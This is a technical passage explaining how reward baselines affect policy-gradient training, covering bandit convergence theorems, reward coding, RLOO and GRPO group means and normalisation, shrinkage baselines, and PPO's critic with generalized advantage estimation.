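Chung and colleagues ran the natural-gradient version with the same baseline of −1, using 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes. Runs ended on the wrong arm 5% of the time at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest. They also proved that any fixed negative baseline, with any fixed step size, leaves a positive probability of choosing the wrong arm forever. A fixed baseline between 0 and 1 prevents this, because a sample of either arm raises the right arm's probability.

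A second proposition covers baselines of the form $b^*+\varepsilon$ in the same problem. For $\varepsilon$ between −1 and 1, the policy converges to the right arm. Below −1, it can settle permanently on the wrong one. At 1 or above, the policy gets arbitrarily close to always choosing the right arm, but it may not stay there. Baselines with $\varepsilon=-1.5$ and $\varepsilon=1.5$ have equal variance, but only the lower one can make the policy settle on the wrong arm.

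With three arms, even the minimum-variance baseline can let the policy settle on the wrong arm. When the arms with rewards 1, 0.7 and 0 are equally likely, $b^*$ is about 0.57, so sampling the middle arm reinforces it. If the policy keeps sampling that arm, $b^*$ falls towards 0.5 and the reinforcement continues. Chung and colleagues proved that the natural gradient with this baseline has a positive probability of ending on the middle arm. They also proved that any fixed baseline between 0.7 and 1 leads to the best arm with probability 1, despite its higher variance. Such a baseline gives only the best arm a positive advantage, so sampling a wrong arm never reinforces it.

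Nobody knows the best and second-best rewards in advance, so this baseline is hard to choose deliberately. Still, minimising variance can be the wrong goal when it puts the baseline below a mediocre reward.

### Why the expected reward works as a baseline

Chung and Thomas later worked with Jincheng Mei and others on *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), which gives a more general reason why variance can't explain these results. Without a baseline, the expected squared size of the natural-gradient update is

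$$\sum_a \frac{r(a)^2}{\pi(a)}.$$

With the expected reward $V$ as the baseline, the main term becomes $\sum_a (r(a)-V)^2/\pi(a)$. This sum and the one without a baseline both grow without limit as the policy's probability of choosing one arm approaches 1, because the probabilities of the other arms go to zero. The variance is therefore unbounded in both cases.

The baseline still affects which arm the policy converges to. If all rewards are positive and there is no baseline, the policy has a positive probability of converging to a wrong arm. With $V$ as the baseline, it converges to the best arm with probability 1, and the expected gap between its reward and the best possible reward is $O(1/t)$ after $t$ updates.

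The proof depends on how quickly the other arms lose probability when a policy keeps sampling the same wrong arm. Without a baseline, each sample adds at least a constant amount to that arm's parameter, so the combined probability of the other arms falls exponentially. With $V$ as the baseline, the updates shrink, because $V$ approaches the wrong arm's reward as that arm becomes more likely, and the advantage $r(a)-V$ goes to zero. The parameter then grows only like $\log t$, and the combined probability of the other arms falls no faster than $1/t$.

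If the probability of the other arms falls as $1/t$, the policy is certain to sample one of them eventually, because the sum $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots$ is infinite. Under exponential decay the corresponding sum is finite, so the policy may never try another arm. Once the policy has sampled a better arm often enough, $V$ rises above the wrong arm's reward, and further samples of the wrong arm lower that arm's probability.

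In the three-arm example, as the policy chooses the middle arm more often, the expected reward $V$ rises towards 0.7 while the minimum-variance baseline $b^*$ falls towards 0.5. Reinforcement of that arm therefore fades if the baseline is $V$ but continues if it is $b^*$.

The convergence theorem requires the baseline to be the exact expected reward, which Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) call unrealistic in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*. When rewards are noisy, the theorem also requires a step size calculated from quantities that a real learner would not know. Convergence can be very slow. In one simulation with 20 arms, the best arm had a mean reward of 0.97 and the policy started with 88% of its probability on an arm worth 0.95. The policy took about eight million updates to leave that arm.

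### Which results hold for the ordinary gradient?

The theorems above on permanent failure are for the natural gradient. PPO, RLOO and GRPO use the ordinary gradient, usually with an optimiser such as Adam that rescales the steps, so the theorems do not apply to them directly.

For the ordinary gradient, several theorems guarantee that the policy eventually converges to the best arm in bandits. Chung and colleagues proved this for two arms with any bounded baseline and suitably decreasing step sizes. Mei and colleagues proved it for any number of arms with no baseline and a sufficiently small constant step size, at the same $O(1/t)$ rate that the natural gradient achieves with its idealised baseline. *Small steps no more* (2025) proved convergence for any constant step size, because the factor $1-\pi(a)$ slows the policy's concentration on one arm enough that it never samples only that arm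 forever. The last two results assume that no two arms have the same mean reward.

These statements are about infinitely long training, but the baseline still affects what happens along the way. In *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) compared the ordinary gradient with and without the expected reward as a baseline, for arms with fixed rewards. Both versions reach the best arm at any constant step size. With the baseline, every sample after some point makes the best arm more likely. Without it, if any worse arm has a positive reward, some samples will always make the best arm less likely, because each sample of the worse arm reinforces that arm. These setbacks become smaller as the policy improves, but early ones can take up much of a limited training budget.

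Chung and colleagues saw such delays in their ordinary-gradient runs on the three-arm problem. Starting from equal probabilities, some of the 40 runs with $\varepsilon=-1/2$ had not found the best arm by the end, while every run with the other baselines had. In a harder version, where each of the two worse arms started with about 49% of the probability, runs with the minimum-variance baseline learned more slowly, and a few also failed to find the best arm in time. The differences shrank when the step size was small.

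Results are less uniform in problems with several steps. In one test, an agent moved through a 10-by-10 grid divided into four rooms. Two nearby rooms held goals worth 0.3 and 0.6, and the farthest held one worth 1. With the natural gradient, low baselines made the agent's choices nearly deterministic early on, and it often got stuck. At $\varepsilon=-1$, it ended up unable to reach any goal within the time limit. With higher baselines, the agent's behaviour stayed more varied and it earned more reward, although it did not fully converge to the best route.

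With the ordinary gradient in the same rooms, $+\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ gave similar results. Chung and colleagues suspected that a fixed $\varepsilon$ was the wrong size, since the advantages ranged from about 0.001 to 0.1, so they tried again with $\varepsilon$ scaled to the advantages. The high baselines then kept the agent's behaviour more varied, as predicted, but this time the agent earned less reward, so more exploration did not always help.

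Another result supports the claim that the feedback between updates and samples causes the failure. If a separate policy chooses the samples and keeps trying every arm often enough, and the update corrects for the difference between the two policies' probabilities, even the natural gradient converges to the best arm with any bounded baseline. The baseline can still change the variance, but it can no longer keep the better arm from being sampled.

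### A baseline that is right only on average

A baseline can equal the average reward across all tasks and still be wrong for each one. Liu and colleagues give an example with an easy task and a hard one, which the learner faces equally often. In the easy task, the right action earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0.9. In the hard task, they earn 0.2 and 0. As the policy improves, the average reward approaches 0.6. With 0.6 as the baseline, the wrong action in the easy task has an advantage of +0.3, and the right action in the hard task has an advantage of −0.4. Updates on these two actions reinforce the mistake and discourage the correct choice, even though the average gradient still points the right way.

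Language-model training could produce the same mismatch if every prompt shared one baseline, because prompts differ in difficulty. Using a separate mean for each prompt avoids this mismatch.

Liu and colleagues then tested the idea with PPO on 16 video games, each with 200 training levels. They gave the level's identity to the critic but not to the policy. With a separate critic output for each level, the average normalised score on unseen levels rose by 40.8%. In a simpler pole-balancing task with two levels, the change made no systematic difference when the levels were identical, which suggests that the gain came from separating levels with different expected rewards. But PPO also used the critic's predictions to estimate future rewards in these experiments, so a better baseline may account for only part of the improvement.

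### "No baseline" means a baseline of zero

Leaving out the baseline is the same as setting it to zero, so the result depends on how the developer codes success and failure. If $r$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, recoding the rewards as +1 and −1 gives the update $(2r-1)\,s = 2\,(r-0.5)\,s$, which has the baseline of 0.5 mentioned earlier. With plain gradient steps, the factor of 2 doubles the step size. Adam largely cancels this factor because it divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size, but the baseline of 0.5 remains in both cases.

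Coding right and wrong answers as 2 and 1 has the opposite effect. Without a baseline, this is equivalent to using rewards of 1 and 0 with a baseline of −1, the setting in which up to 22% of Chung and colleagues' natural-gradient runs got stuck. A developer could therefore reproduce that failure without writing a baseline into the loss.

The reward coding also determines whether a baseline appears to reduce variance. In the two-answer example, using the expected reward as the baseline gives a noisier gradient than using zero once the solve rate $p$ exceeds 2/3. *ABC* (2026) also derives this threshold. The threshold applies only to rewards of 0 and 1, and the same variance formula gives different results for the other codings.

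| Reward for wrong / right | Baseline this amounts to on the 0/1 scale | Effect of sampling a wrong answer, with no baseline | When the expected reward is noisier than no baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 1 | 0 | None | $p$ above 2/3 |
| −1 / +1 | 0.5 | Makes it less likely | At every $p$ between 0 and 1 except 0.5 |
| 1 / 2 | −1 | Makes it more likely | Never |

All three codings describe the same task and rank the answers in the same order. An experiment that compares "baseline" with "no baseline" could therefore favour either one, depending on which coding the developer chose, and that choice may have been made for convenience. Subtracting the expected reward removes the dependence on any added constant.

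The theorems on positive rewards fit this pattern. Without a baseline, the natural gradient can fail when every reward is above zero, as in the last row. It can't get stuck this way in the two-answer problem with rewards of 0 and 1, because a wrong answer leaves the policy unchanged and a right one improves it.

### When failure earns exactly zero

A reward of zero for failure prevents wrong answers from reinforcing themselves, but they also contribute nothing to the update. *Zero Collapse* (Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald, 2026) studied a setting where this becomes a problem. A small network bid in a series of five auctions against an opponent who always bid 5, so bids below 5 lost. Winning cost money but earned a payment at the end, for a maximum total reward of 25. A policy that lost all five auctions earned zero.

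In some runs, the policy improved and then collapsed. An update could move most of its bids below 5, after which nearly every episode earned zero. Without a baseline, a batch in which every episode earns zero has a gradient of zero, so the update can't raise the bids. A positive baseline gives losing episodes a negative weight, so the update can move the policy away from losing bids while it still wins occasionally. Once the policy stops winning altogether, a baseline still produces updates, but they don't reliably raise the bids.

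Kumar and colleagues tested REINFORCE with and without a learned baseline, using three random seeds per setting. They also varied the optimiser and whether the network's output function was ReLU, which has a flat region where the gradient is zero, or softplus, which is smooth. In the table, a run is successful if its average reward over the last 100 rounds of training was at least 5.

| Optimiser and output | Successful runs without a baseline | Successful runs with a baseline |
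|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD, ReLU, three learning rates | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Plain SGD, softplus, learning rate $10^{-5}$ | 3 of 3, with frequent drops in reward | 3 of 3, with far fewer drops |
| Plain SGD, softplus, learning rate $10^{-4}$ | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| SGD with normalised steps, ReLU, three step lengths | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Adam, softplus, three learning rates | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

The baseline helped most clearly with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), softplus outputs and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. There it made training much steadier, although all the runs ended with a high reward with or without it. At a learning rate ten times higher, it did not prevent failure, and with ReLU outputs it did not change the number of successful runs.

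Controlling the step length had a much larger effect. Normalised SGD divides each update by the size of the gradient, so every step moves the parameters by about the same distance. All 18 of its ReLU runs succeeded, with or without a baseline. One likely reason is that a baseline steadies plain SGD partly by preventing occasional very large steps, which normalisation already does. The comparison is imperfect because the software normalised the gradients of the policy and the baseline network together, so adding the baseline also reduced the policy's share of each step.

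## What does averaging over sibling answers do in RLOO and GRPO?

Averaging the rewards of sibling answers (the responses sampled for the same prompt) estimates the model's expected reward on that prompt, which is the solve rate when rewards are 0 or 1. Subtracting this average gives an answer a positive advantage when it scores higher than the model usually does on that prompt. RLOO's leave-one-out mean and GRPO's group mean give the same advantages up to a constant factor, but GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes how much each prompt counts.

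### Leaving one answer out changes only the scale

The rewards in a group of $G$ answers add up to $G\bar r$, and also to $r_i + (G-1)\bar r_{-i}$. Therefore

$$r_i - \bar r = r_i - \frac{r_i + (G-1)\bar r_{-i}}{G} = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i - \bar r_{-i}), \qquad\text{so}\qquad r_i - \bar r_{-i} = \frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_i - \bar r).$$

In the earlier example with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, subtracting the group mean gives 0.75 and −0.25, and multiplying these by 4/3 gives RLOO's 1 and −1/3.

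Murphy derives the same identity in his survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) notes that software can therefore subtract one shared mean from the whole group and divide the summed update by $G-1$ instead of $G$. The factor $G/(G-1)$ is 2 for a pair of answers and 1.02 for a group of 64. If group sizes vary, no single learning rate can compensate for this factor, so subtracting the group mean and dividing by $G$ gives small groups slightly too little weight.

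### Every update is a comparison of pairs

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, rewrite RLOO's gradient estimate for one prompt as an average over all pairs of answers:

$$\hat g = \frac{2}{G(G-1)}\sum_{i<j} \tfrac12\,(s_i - s_j)(r_i - r_j).$$

A pair with equal rewards contributes nothing. A pair with one right answer and one wrong answer moves the policy toward the right one and away from the wrong one. If four answers get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, three of the six pairs contribute.

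Statisticians call an average of this kind a *U-statistic*. Wassily Hoeffding showed in 1948 how to split its error into uncorrelated parts. If $V$ is the true expected reward for the prompt and $g$ the true gradient, the split is

$$\hat g - g = \Big[\frac1G\sum_i (r_i - V)\,s_i - g\Big] - \frac1G\sum_i (\bar r_{-i} - V)\,s_i.$$

The bracket is the error of an *oracle* estimator, one that somehow knows $V$ and uses it as the baseline. The last sum is the extra error from having to estimate $V$ from the siblings. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, give the exact variance for a prompt as

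$$\frac{c_2}{G} + \frac{c_3}{G(G-1)}, \qquad c_3 = \mathbb{E}\|s\|^2\,\mathrm{Var}(r) + \|g\|^2,$$

where $c_2$ is the oracle's variance with a single response. The extra error falls roughly as $1/G^2$, so it shrinks faster than the ordinary sampling noise. In the two-answer example at a solve rate of 0.8, the numbers are as follows.

| Answers per prompt | Variance with the true mean | Variance with the leave-one-out mean | Increase |
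|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0288 | 0.0544 | 89% |
| 4 | 0.0144 | 0.0187 | 30% |
| 8 | 0.0072 | 0.0081 | 13% |
| 64 | 0.00090 | 0.00091 | 1.4% |

Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in real gradients. They used 500 arithmetic questions and three versions of a model with half a billion parameters: the base model, an instruction-tuned one, and the tuned one with solved examples in its prompt. With eight answers per question, the error was close to the oracle's, and with 32 or 64 it was nearly indistinguishable from the oracle's. A baseline of zero gave the largest error in every condition.

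They also prove that, for large groups, no baseline that depends only on the prompt does better. But the proof assumes the reward is uncorrelated with the squared score norm, which is not true in the two-answer example. They defend the assumption by citing the success of PPO and similar algorithms, which is indirect evidence. Matching the oracle therefore means estimating the mean reward well, which is not the same as finding the best baseline.

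### How many answers should a group contain?

A larger group gives a better baseline, but if the total number of responses is fixed it also means fewer prompts. With $B$ prompts per update and $N = BG$ responses, Gong and colleagues' formula for the whole batch becomes

$$\frac{c_1}{B} + \frac{c_2}{BG} + \frac{c_3}{BG(G-1)} = \frac1N\Big[c_1 G + c_2 + \frac{c_3}{G-1}\Big],$$

where $c_1$ measures how much the true gradient differs between prompts, and $c_2$ and $c_3$ are now averages over prompts. The minimum is at $G^* = 1 + \sqrt{c_3/c_1}$. If $c_3$ is 49 times $c_1$, for example, the best group size is 8. The budget $N$ does not appear in $G^*$, so a developer with more computing power should spend it on more prompts.

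Training results only loosely support this rule. Zhou and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with 1,024 responses per update and groups of 4 to 128, running each setting five times. Groups of 32 scored highest at every checkpoint except the earliest, but most differences were not statistically significant. On the harder MATH dataset, they ran a 7-billion-parameter model once per setting. The best group size was 64 with 1,024 or 2,048 responses per update and 128 with 4,096, although the theory predicts no change. With 1,024 responses, groups of 4, 8 and 16 scored 76.8%, 74.9% and 77.5%. This uneven pattern suggests that chance differences between runs were about as large as the effect of group size.

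Zhou and colleagues treat the best group size as fixed throughout training. Gong and colleagues measured gradient errors at several checkpoints and found that the best size changes, because $c_1$ and $c_3$ depend on the current policy. They re-estimate it from a pilot sample about every 50 steps. They report better models on maths and coding than with fixed group sizes, with a modest increase in training time.

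### Dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective

If $k$ of $G$ answers are right, the standard deviation of the rewards is $\sigma = \sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that the update for the prompt is then

$$\underbrace{\sigma^2\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)}_{\text{subtract the mean}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \underbrace{\sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)}_{\text{subtract the mean, divide by }\sigma},$$

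where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average scores of the right and wrong answers. Both versions move the policy in the same direction for a given group, but by different amounts. The table shows groups of eight, using the formula for scaled advantages in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantages after centring (right, wrong) | Advantages after scaling (right, wrong) | Multiplier after centring | Multiplier after scaling |
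|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875, −0.125 | 2.65, −0.38 | 0.109 | 0.331 |
| 4 | 0.5, −0.5 | 1, −1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.125, −0.875 | 0.38, −2.65 | 0.109 | 0.331 |

With centring alone, an evenly split group has 2.3 times the multiplier of a group with one right answer. Scaling cuts that ratio to 1.5, so very hard and very easy prompts gain weight relative to the rest. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a "question-level difficulty bias" and proposes Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which omits this scaling and no longer divides each response's loss by its length.

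The reweighting is not a baseline effect. Changing the baseline shifts all the advantages in a group by the same amount and leaves $\sigma$ alone, while dividing by $\sigma$ multiplies them all and preserves their signs. Centring also keeps the average gradient pointing toward a higher mean solve rate, and scaling does not. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025), Davis and Recht show that for large groups the expected update for a prompt with solve rate $p$ approaches

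$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\,\big).$$

Raising one prompt's solve rate from 0 to 10% adds 0.64 to this objective, while raising another's from 45% to 55% adds 0.20. Mean accuracy counts the two improvements equally. Since $\arcsin\sqrt p$ always rises with $p$, a model that could learn to solve every prompt would do so under either objective. The choice between them matters when improving on one prompt makes the model worse on another, or when training stops early.

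Groups of ordinary size don't reach the large-group limit on the hardest prompts. At a solve rate of 5%, two thirds of groups of eight contain no correct answer, and Bay and Yearick calculate that the expected update is 54% of the limit. When they applied their formulas to Big-Math, a collection of about 216,000 problems with recorded solve rates, scaling raised the share of gradient weight on extreme prompts from 13.9% to 24.7%.

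With other kinds of reward, dividing by the standard deviation can even reverse which answer the training favours. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the model samples two forecasts, 80% and 95%. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. If the event happens, the 95% forecast scores higher by 0.17. If it doesn't, the 80% forecast scores higher by 1.39. The 80% forecast scores higher on average, as it should, because $0.3\times1.39$ is more than $0.7\times0.17$. The division turns both gaps into 2, so the 95% forecast now scores higher on average, because it does better when the event happens, which is the more likely outcome.

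*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) identifies this push toward overconfidence in GRPO and finds that GRPO without the division stays calibrated. *AlphaBet* (2026) confirms the effect in a forecasting agent by comparing pairs of runs that differed only in the division. Under two scoring rules, the division made the probabilities progressively worse but did not significantly change the accuracy of the top prediction.

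### When does the division help?

For right-or-wrong rewards, removing the division often makes little difference. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports ablations on a one-billion-parameter model trained on GSM8K for 80 steps. The standard method reached 52.6%, and the Dr. GRPO version reached 52.9% and 54.4% with two random seeds. The Dr. GRPO average is about 1 point higher, which is less than the 1.5-point difference between its seeds, but 80 steps may be too few to show effects that appear later in training.

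Noise in the reward is another reason not to divide by the group's standard deviation. If a reward model gives two nearly identical answers 0.501 and 0.499, the division turns a difference that may be noise into advantages of +1 and −1. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of answers when the reward came from a reward model, but had little effect when rewards were sparse and noise-free.

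*GDPO* (2026) reports a counterexample. A 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained to call software tools, with separate rewards for correct calls and correct formatting. Over five runs, average accuracy was 30.2% with the division and 29.3% without it, but 76% of outputs were correctly formatted with the division and none were without it. Removing the division can apparently leave one reward too weak to learn from when the loss adds several together.

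*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for the division, treating it as a way to adapt the step size to each prompt. Under certain conditions, the paper derives a better convergence guarantee than for centring alone. By that argument, the division should help most while the model is still learning from prompts of very different difficulty, and hardly at all once only a few similar prompts remain.

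### Is the group-relative advantage biased?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, argue that when the baseline is a group average, right answers to hard prompts get too little credit and wrong answers to easy prompts get too small a penalty. Their theorem is about mixed groups, which contain at least one right and one wrong answer. If a group's answers are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy gets no update.

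Take a prompt with a solve rate of 0.1 and groups of four. About 66% of the groups are all wrong. Among the mixed groups, the mean reward averages

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar r \mid \text{mixed}] = \frac{p\,(1-p^{G-1})}{1-p^G-(1-p)^G} = \frac{0.0999}{0.3438} \approx 0.29.$$

So when this prompt produces an update, the baseline averages almost three times the true solve rate. For a prompt with a solve rate of 0.9, the baseline is too low instead, averaging 0.71.

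The theorem is correct, but it does not imply that the average gradient is wrong. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) gives the expected update from a group with $k$ right answers as $\frac{k(G-k)}{G^2}$ times $\frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)}$. Averaging this over all possible groups for the same prompt gives $\left(1-\frac{1}{G}\right)\nabla p$, which has the same direction as the true gradient $\nabla p$.

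| Right answers out of 4 | Probability | $k(G-k)/G^2$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.61% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 29.16% | 0.1875 | 0.05468 |
| 2 | 4.86% | 0.25 | 0.01215 |
| 3 | 0.36% | 0.1875 | 0.00068 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.0675. Dividing by $p(1-p) = 0.09$ gives an expected gradient of $0.75\,\nabla p$. The 0.75 is the usual factor of $(G-1)/G$, and it is the same for prompts of every difficulty.

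In RLOO, the errors cancel when uniform groups are included in the average. With the true solve rate as the baseline, a wrong answer to this prompt would have an advantage of −0.1. In mixed groups its RLOO advantage averages −0.37, which is much too negative. But only 27% of wrong answers are in mixed groups, and the rest get zero, so the overall average is −0.1. A right answer is in a mixed group 99.9% of the time, and its advantage there averages 0.90, which is correct. With GRPO's group mean, it averages 0.68. Nearly all of the difference comes from including the answer's own reward in the mean, which shrinks the advantages of wrong answers by the same factor. Yang and colleagues themselves state that the group mean is unbiased when uniform groups are counted.

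Discarding uniform groups can change the objective, depending on what replaces them. If the software resamples the *same* prompt until it gets a mixed group, it divides that prompt's expected update by the probability of a mixed group. With groups of four, this multiplies the update by 2.9 at a solve rate of 0.1 and by 1.14 at 0.5. Hard prompts then get extra weight, whereas Yang and colleagues warn about hard prompts being neglected.

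DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization), a variant of GRPO, samples extra prompts and keeps only the groups that contain both correct and incorrect answers. If it draws the extra prompts at random, the filter keeps a hard prompt less often, but the prompt's update is larger when it is kept, and the two effects cancel exactly. With centred advantages, this kind of filtering makes the average step larger without changing the relative weights of the prompts.

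Yang and colleagues' remedy, History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW), tracks the model's recent accuracy $C$ across batches. If a group's mean reward $\bar r$ is below $C$, HA-DW treats the prompt as hard and multiplies the advantages of right answers by $e^{|\bar r - C|}$ and those of wrong answers by $e^{-|\bar r - C|}$. For easy prompts, it swaps the two factors. A constant then scales all the weights. With a group mean of 0.25 and $C = 0.5$, the advantages of 0.75 and −0.25 become 0.96 and −0.19 before this scaling. This is the same as lowering the baseline from 0.25 to 0.17 and enlarging the step by 16%.

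They added HA-DW to GRPO, DAPO and a third variant, GSPO, on three models. The average score on five maths benchmarks rose in all nine comparisons, by 0.9 to 2.9 points. For GRPO the results were:

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with HA-DW |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 46.5 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.6 | 52.5 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.7 | 27.1 |

On the MATH-500 problem set, the 4B model scored 3.4 points higher on the hard problems and about the same on the easier ones. Replacing the tracked accuracy with a fixed threshold of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 still gave averages of 47.8 to 48.1, so most of the improvement does not depend on tracking past accuracy. These results are evidence that giving more credit for rare successes can help. They don't show that the original gradient was biased, because a deliberate change of objective could produce the same gains.

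### Better and worse estimates of the same mean

A group of four answers gives a rough estimate of a prompt's solve rate. The average over the other prompts in the batch is much less noisy, but it ignores how difficult this particular prompt is. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Variance*, mix the two:

$$b_i = (1-\lambda)\,\bar r_{-i} + \lambda\,\bar r_{\text{other prompts}}, \qquad \lambda^* = \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{v}{v+s}.$$

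Here $n$ is the number of prompts in the batch, $v$ is the average variance of the leave-one-out mean, and $s$ is the variance of the true solve rates across prompts. Statisticians call this *shrinkage* because it pulls each estimate toward a common average. The method estimates $\lambda$ from the other prompts' rewards, which keeps the average gradient correct.

If solve rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the batch were large, the expected squared error of each baseline would be:

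| Answers per prompt | Leave-one-out mean | Mean of other prompts | Best mixture | Best $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.056 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.056 | 0.083 | 0.033 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.024 | 0.083 | 0.019 | 0.22 |

Zeng and colleagues measured the benefit of shrinkage on a 4-billion-parameter model, using large samples to approximate the true values. With 2, 4 and 8 answers per prompt, shrinkage cut the baseline's squared error by 39%, 25% and 13% compared with RLOO. The gradient's squared error fell by 12.5%, 8.6% and 5.7%. The gradient improved less because most of its error comes from the choice of prompts and responses, which no estimate of the mean can remove.

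They also trained a half-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with shrinkage and five other baselines, averaging results over five seeds. Shrinkage scored 55.2%, 57.3% and 58.9% with 2, 4 and 8 answers per prompt. The best of the others scored 54.8%, 56.5% and 58.3%, and the worst 53.7%, 55.3% and 57.2%. Doubling the number of answers per prompt usually helped more than choosing a better baseline, but it also doubled the total number of answers to generate.

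The gains were larger on logic puzzles. With puzzles of similar difficulty, for instance, accuracy rose from 20.3% under RLOO to 25.7% with shrinkage. Lower variance may not fully explain this, because shrinkage also changes the updates in uniform groups. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.4 and the other prompts have a mean reward of 0.5. In an all-wrong group, each answer then has a baseline of 0.2 and an advantage of −0.2, whereas RLOO would give it an advantage of zero. These extra updates cancel on average, but they push the policy away from the wrong answers it has just sampled. In the bandit experiments, similar pushes helped policies avoid getting stuck. Zeng and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

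Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) go further in *REINFORCE++*, where the basic method subtracts the mean of the whole batch and divides by its standard deviation. It can therefore work with a single answer per prompt, but every prompt gets the same baseline, whatever its difficulty. That baseline was good enough in a test of general chat ability, where the method scored 46.7 with one answer per prompt, against 46.8 for GRPO and 44.6 for RLOO with four answers each.

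Dividing by the group's own standard deviation can never produce an advantage larger than $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 2.65 for a group of eight. GRPO's advantages therefore don't "explode" when the rewards in a group are nearly equal, contrary to what Hu and colleagues argue. The danger, as described above, is that tiny differences in reward receive full-sized advantages.

A second version of REINFORCE++ subtracts the group mean and then divides by the standard deviation of the batch. All prompts in a batch share that divisor, so it doesn't change their relative weights. Comparing this version with GRPO therefore comes close to isolating the effect of scaling each group separately. When a 7-billion-parameter model solved maths problems using Python, this version averaged 24.1% across several competitions and GRPO averaged 22.6%, although the two also used different KL penalties. Hu and colleagues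 cite a larger study, ScaleRL, which used 16,000 GPU-hours and found batch-level scaling only "slightly superior" to scaling by group.

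## What does PPO's learned value function add?

PPO's learned value function, the critic, provides a separate baseline at every token. Its estimates can also replace part of the reward a response later earns, and a parameter $\lambda$ controls how much. At $\lambda=1$ the critic is only a baseline, so its errors add noise without changing the average gradient. At lower values, its errors can also bias the gradient. On reasoning tasks, critics are often poor at distinguishing good steps from bad ones, but in recent experiments they still improved training when batches were small.

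### How the critic's predictions enter the update

Developers usually build the critic from a copy of the language model, with a new output layer that produces a single number. The critic predicts the reward of the finished response from the prompt and the tokens so far. Training minimises the squared difference between the prediction and the actual reward. If a checker grades only the final answer, every token in a response has the same target, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the targets don't identify the step where a solution went wrong.

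Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which John Schulman and others introduced in 2015, starts from the change in the prediction at each token. Let $V_t$ be the prediction just before token $t$, and let $r$ be the reward after the last token, $T$. Then

$$\delta_t = V_{t+1}-V_t \ \ (t<T), \qquad \delta_T = r-V_T, \qquad A_t = \delta_t+\lambda\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

Suppose a three-token response earns a reward of 1.

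| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction before the token, $V_t$ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Change, $\delta_t$ | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Advantage at $\lambda=1$ | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Advantage at $\lambda=0.5$ | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Advantage at $\lambda=0$ | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

At $\lambda=1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, which leaves $r-V_t$. At $\lambda=0$ the update discourages token 1 because the prediction fell after that token, even though the response was correct.

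Collecting terms separates the critic's two roles:

$$A_t = \underbrace{-V_t}_{\text{baseline}} + \underbrace{(1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{k-1}V_{t+k}}_{\text{replaces part of the reward}} + \lambda^{T-t}\,r.$$

Errors in the baseline $V_t$ don't change the average gradient. PPO also uses later value predictions to estimate the advantage of token $t$, which is called *bootstrapping*. These predictions depend on token $t$, so errors in them can make the update favour the wrong token.

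In the example, suppose the prediction of 0.3 should have been 0.6. At $\lambda=1$, correcting it changes only token 2's advantage, from 0.7 to 0.4. At $\lambda=0$, the correction also changes token 1's advantage from −0.2 to +0.1, which reverses the direction of its update. A perfect critic would give the right average gradient at any $\lambda$, and a lower $\lambda$ would usually reduce noise by replacing the outcome of one continuation with an average over many.

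With a fixed $\lambda$, PPO relies more on the critic as responses get longer. At $\lambda=0.95$, the actual reward has a weight of about 8% in the first token's advantage for a 50-token response. For a 1,000-token response, the weight is below $10^{-22}$, so the advantages of early tokens depend almost entirely on the critic's predictions.

### Early evidence against bootstrapping

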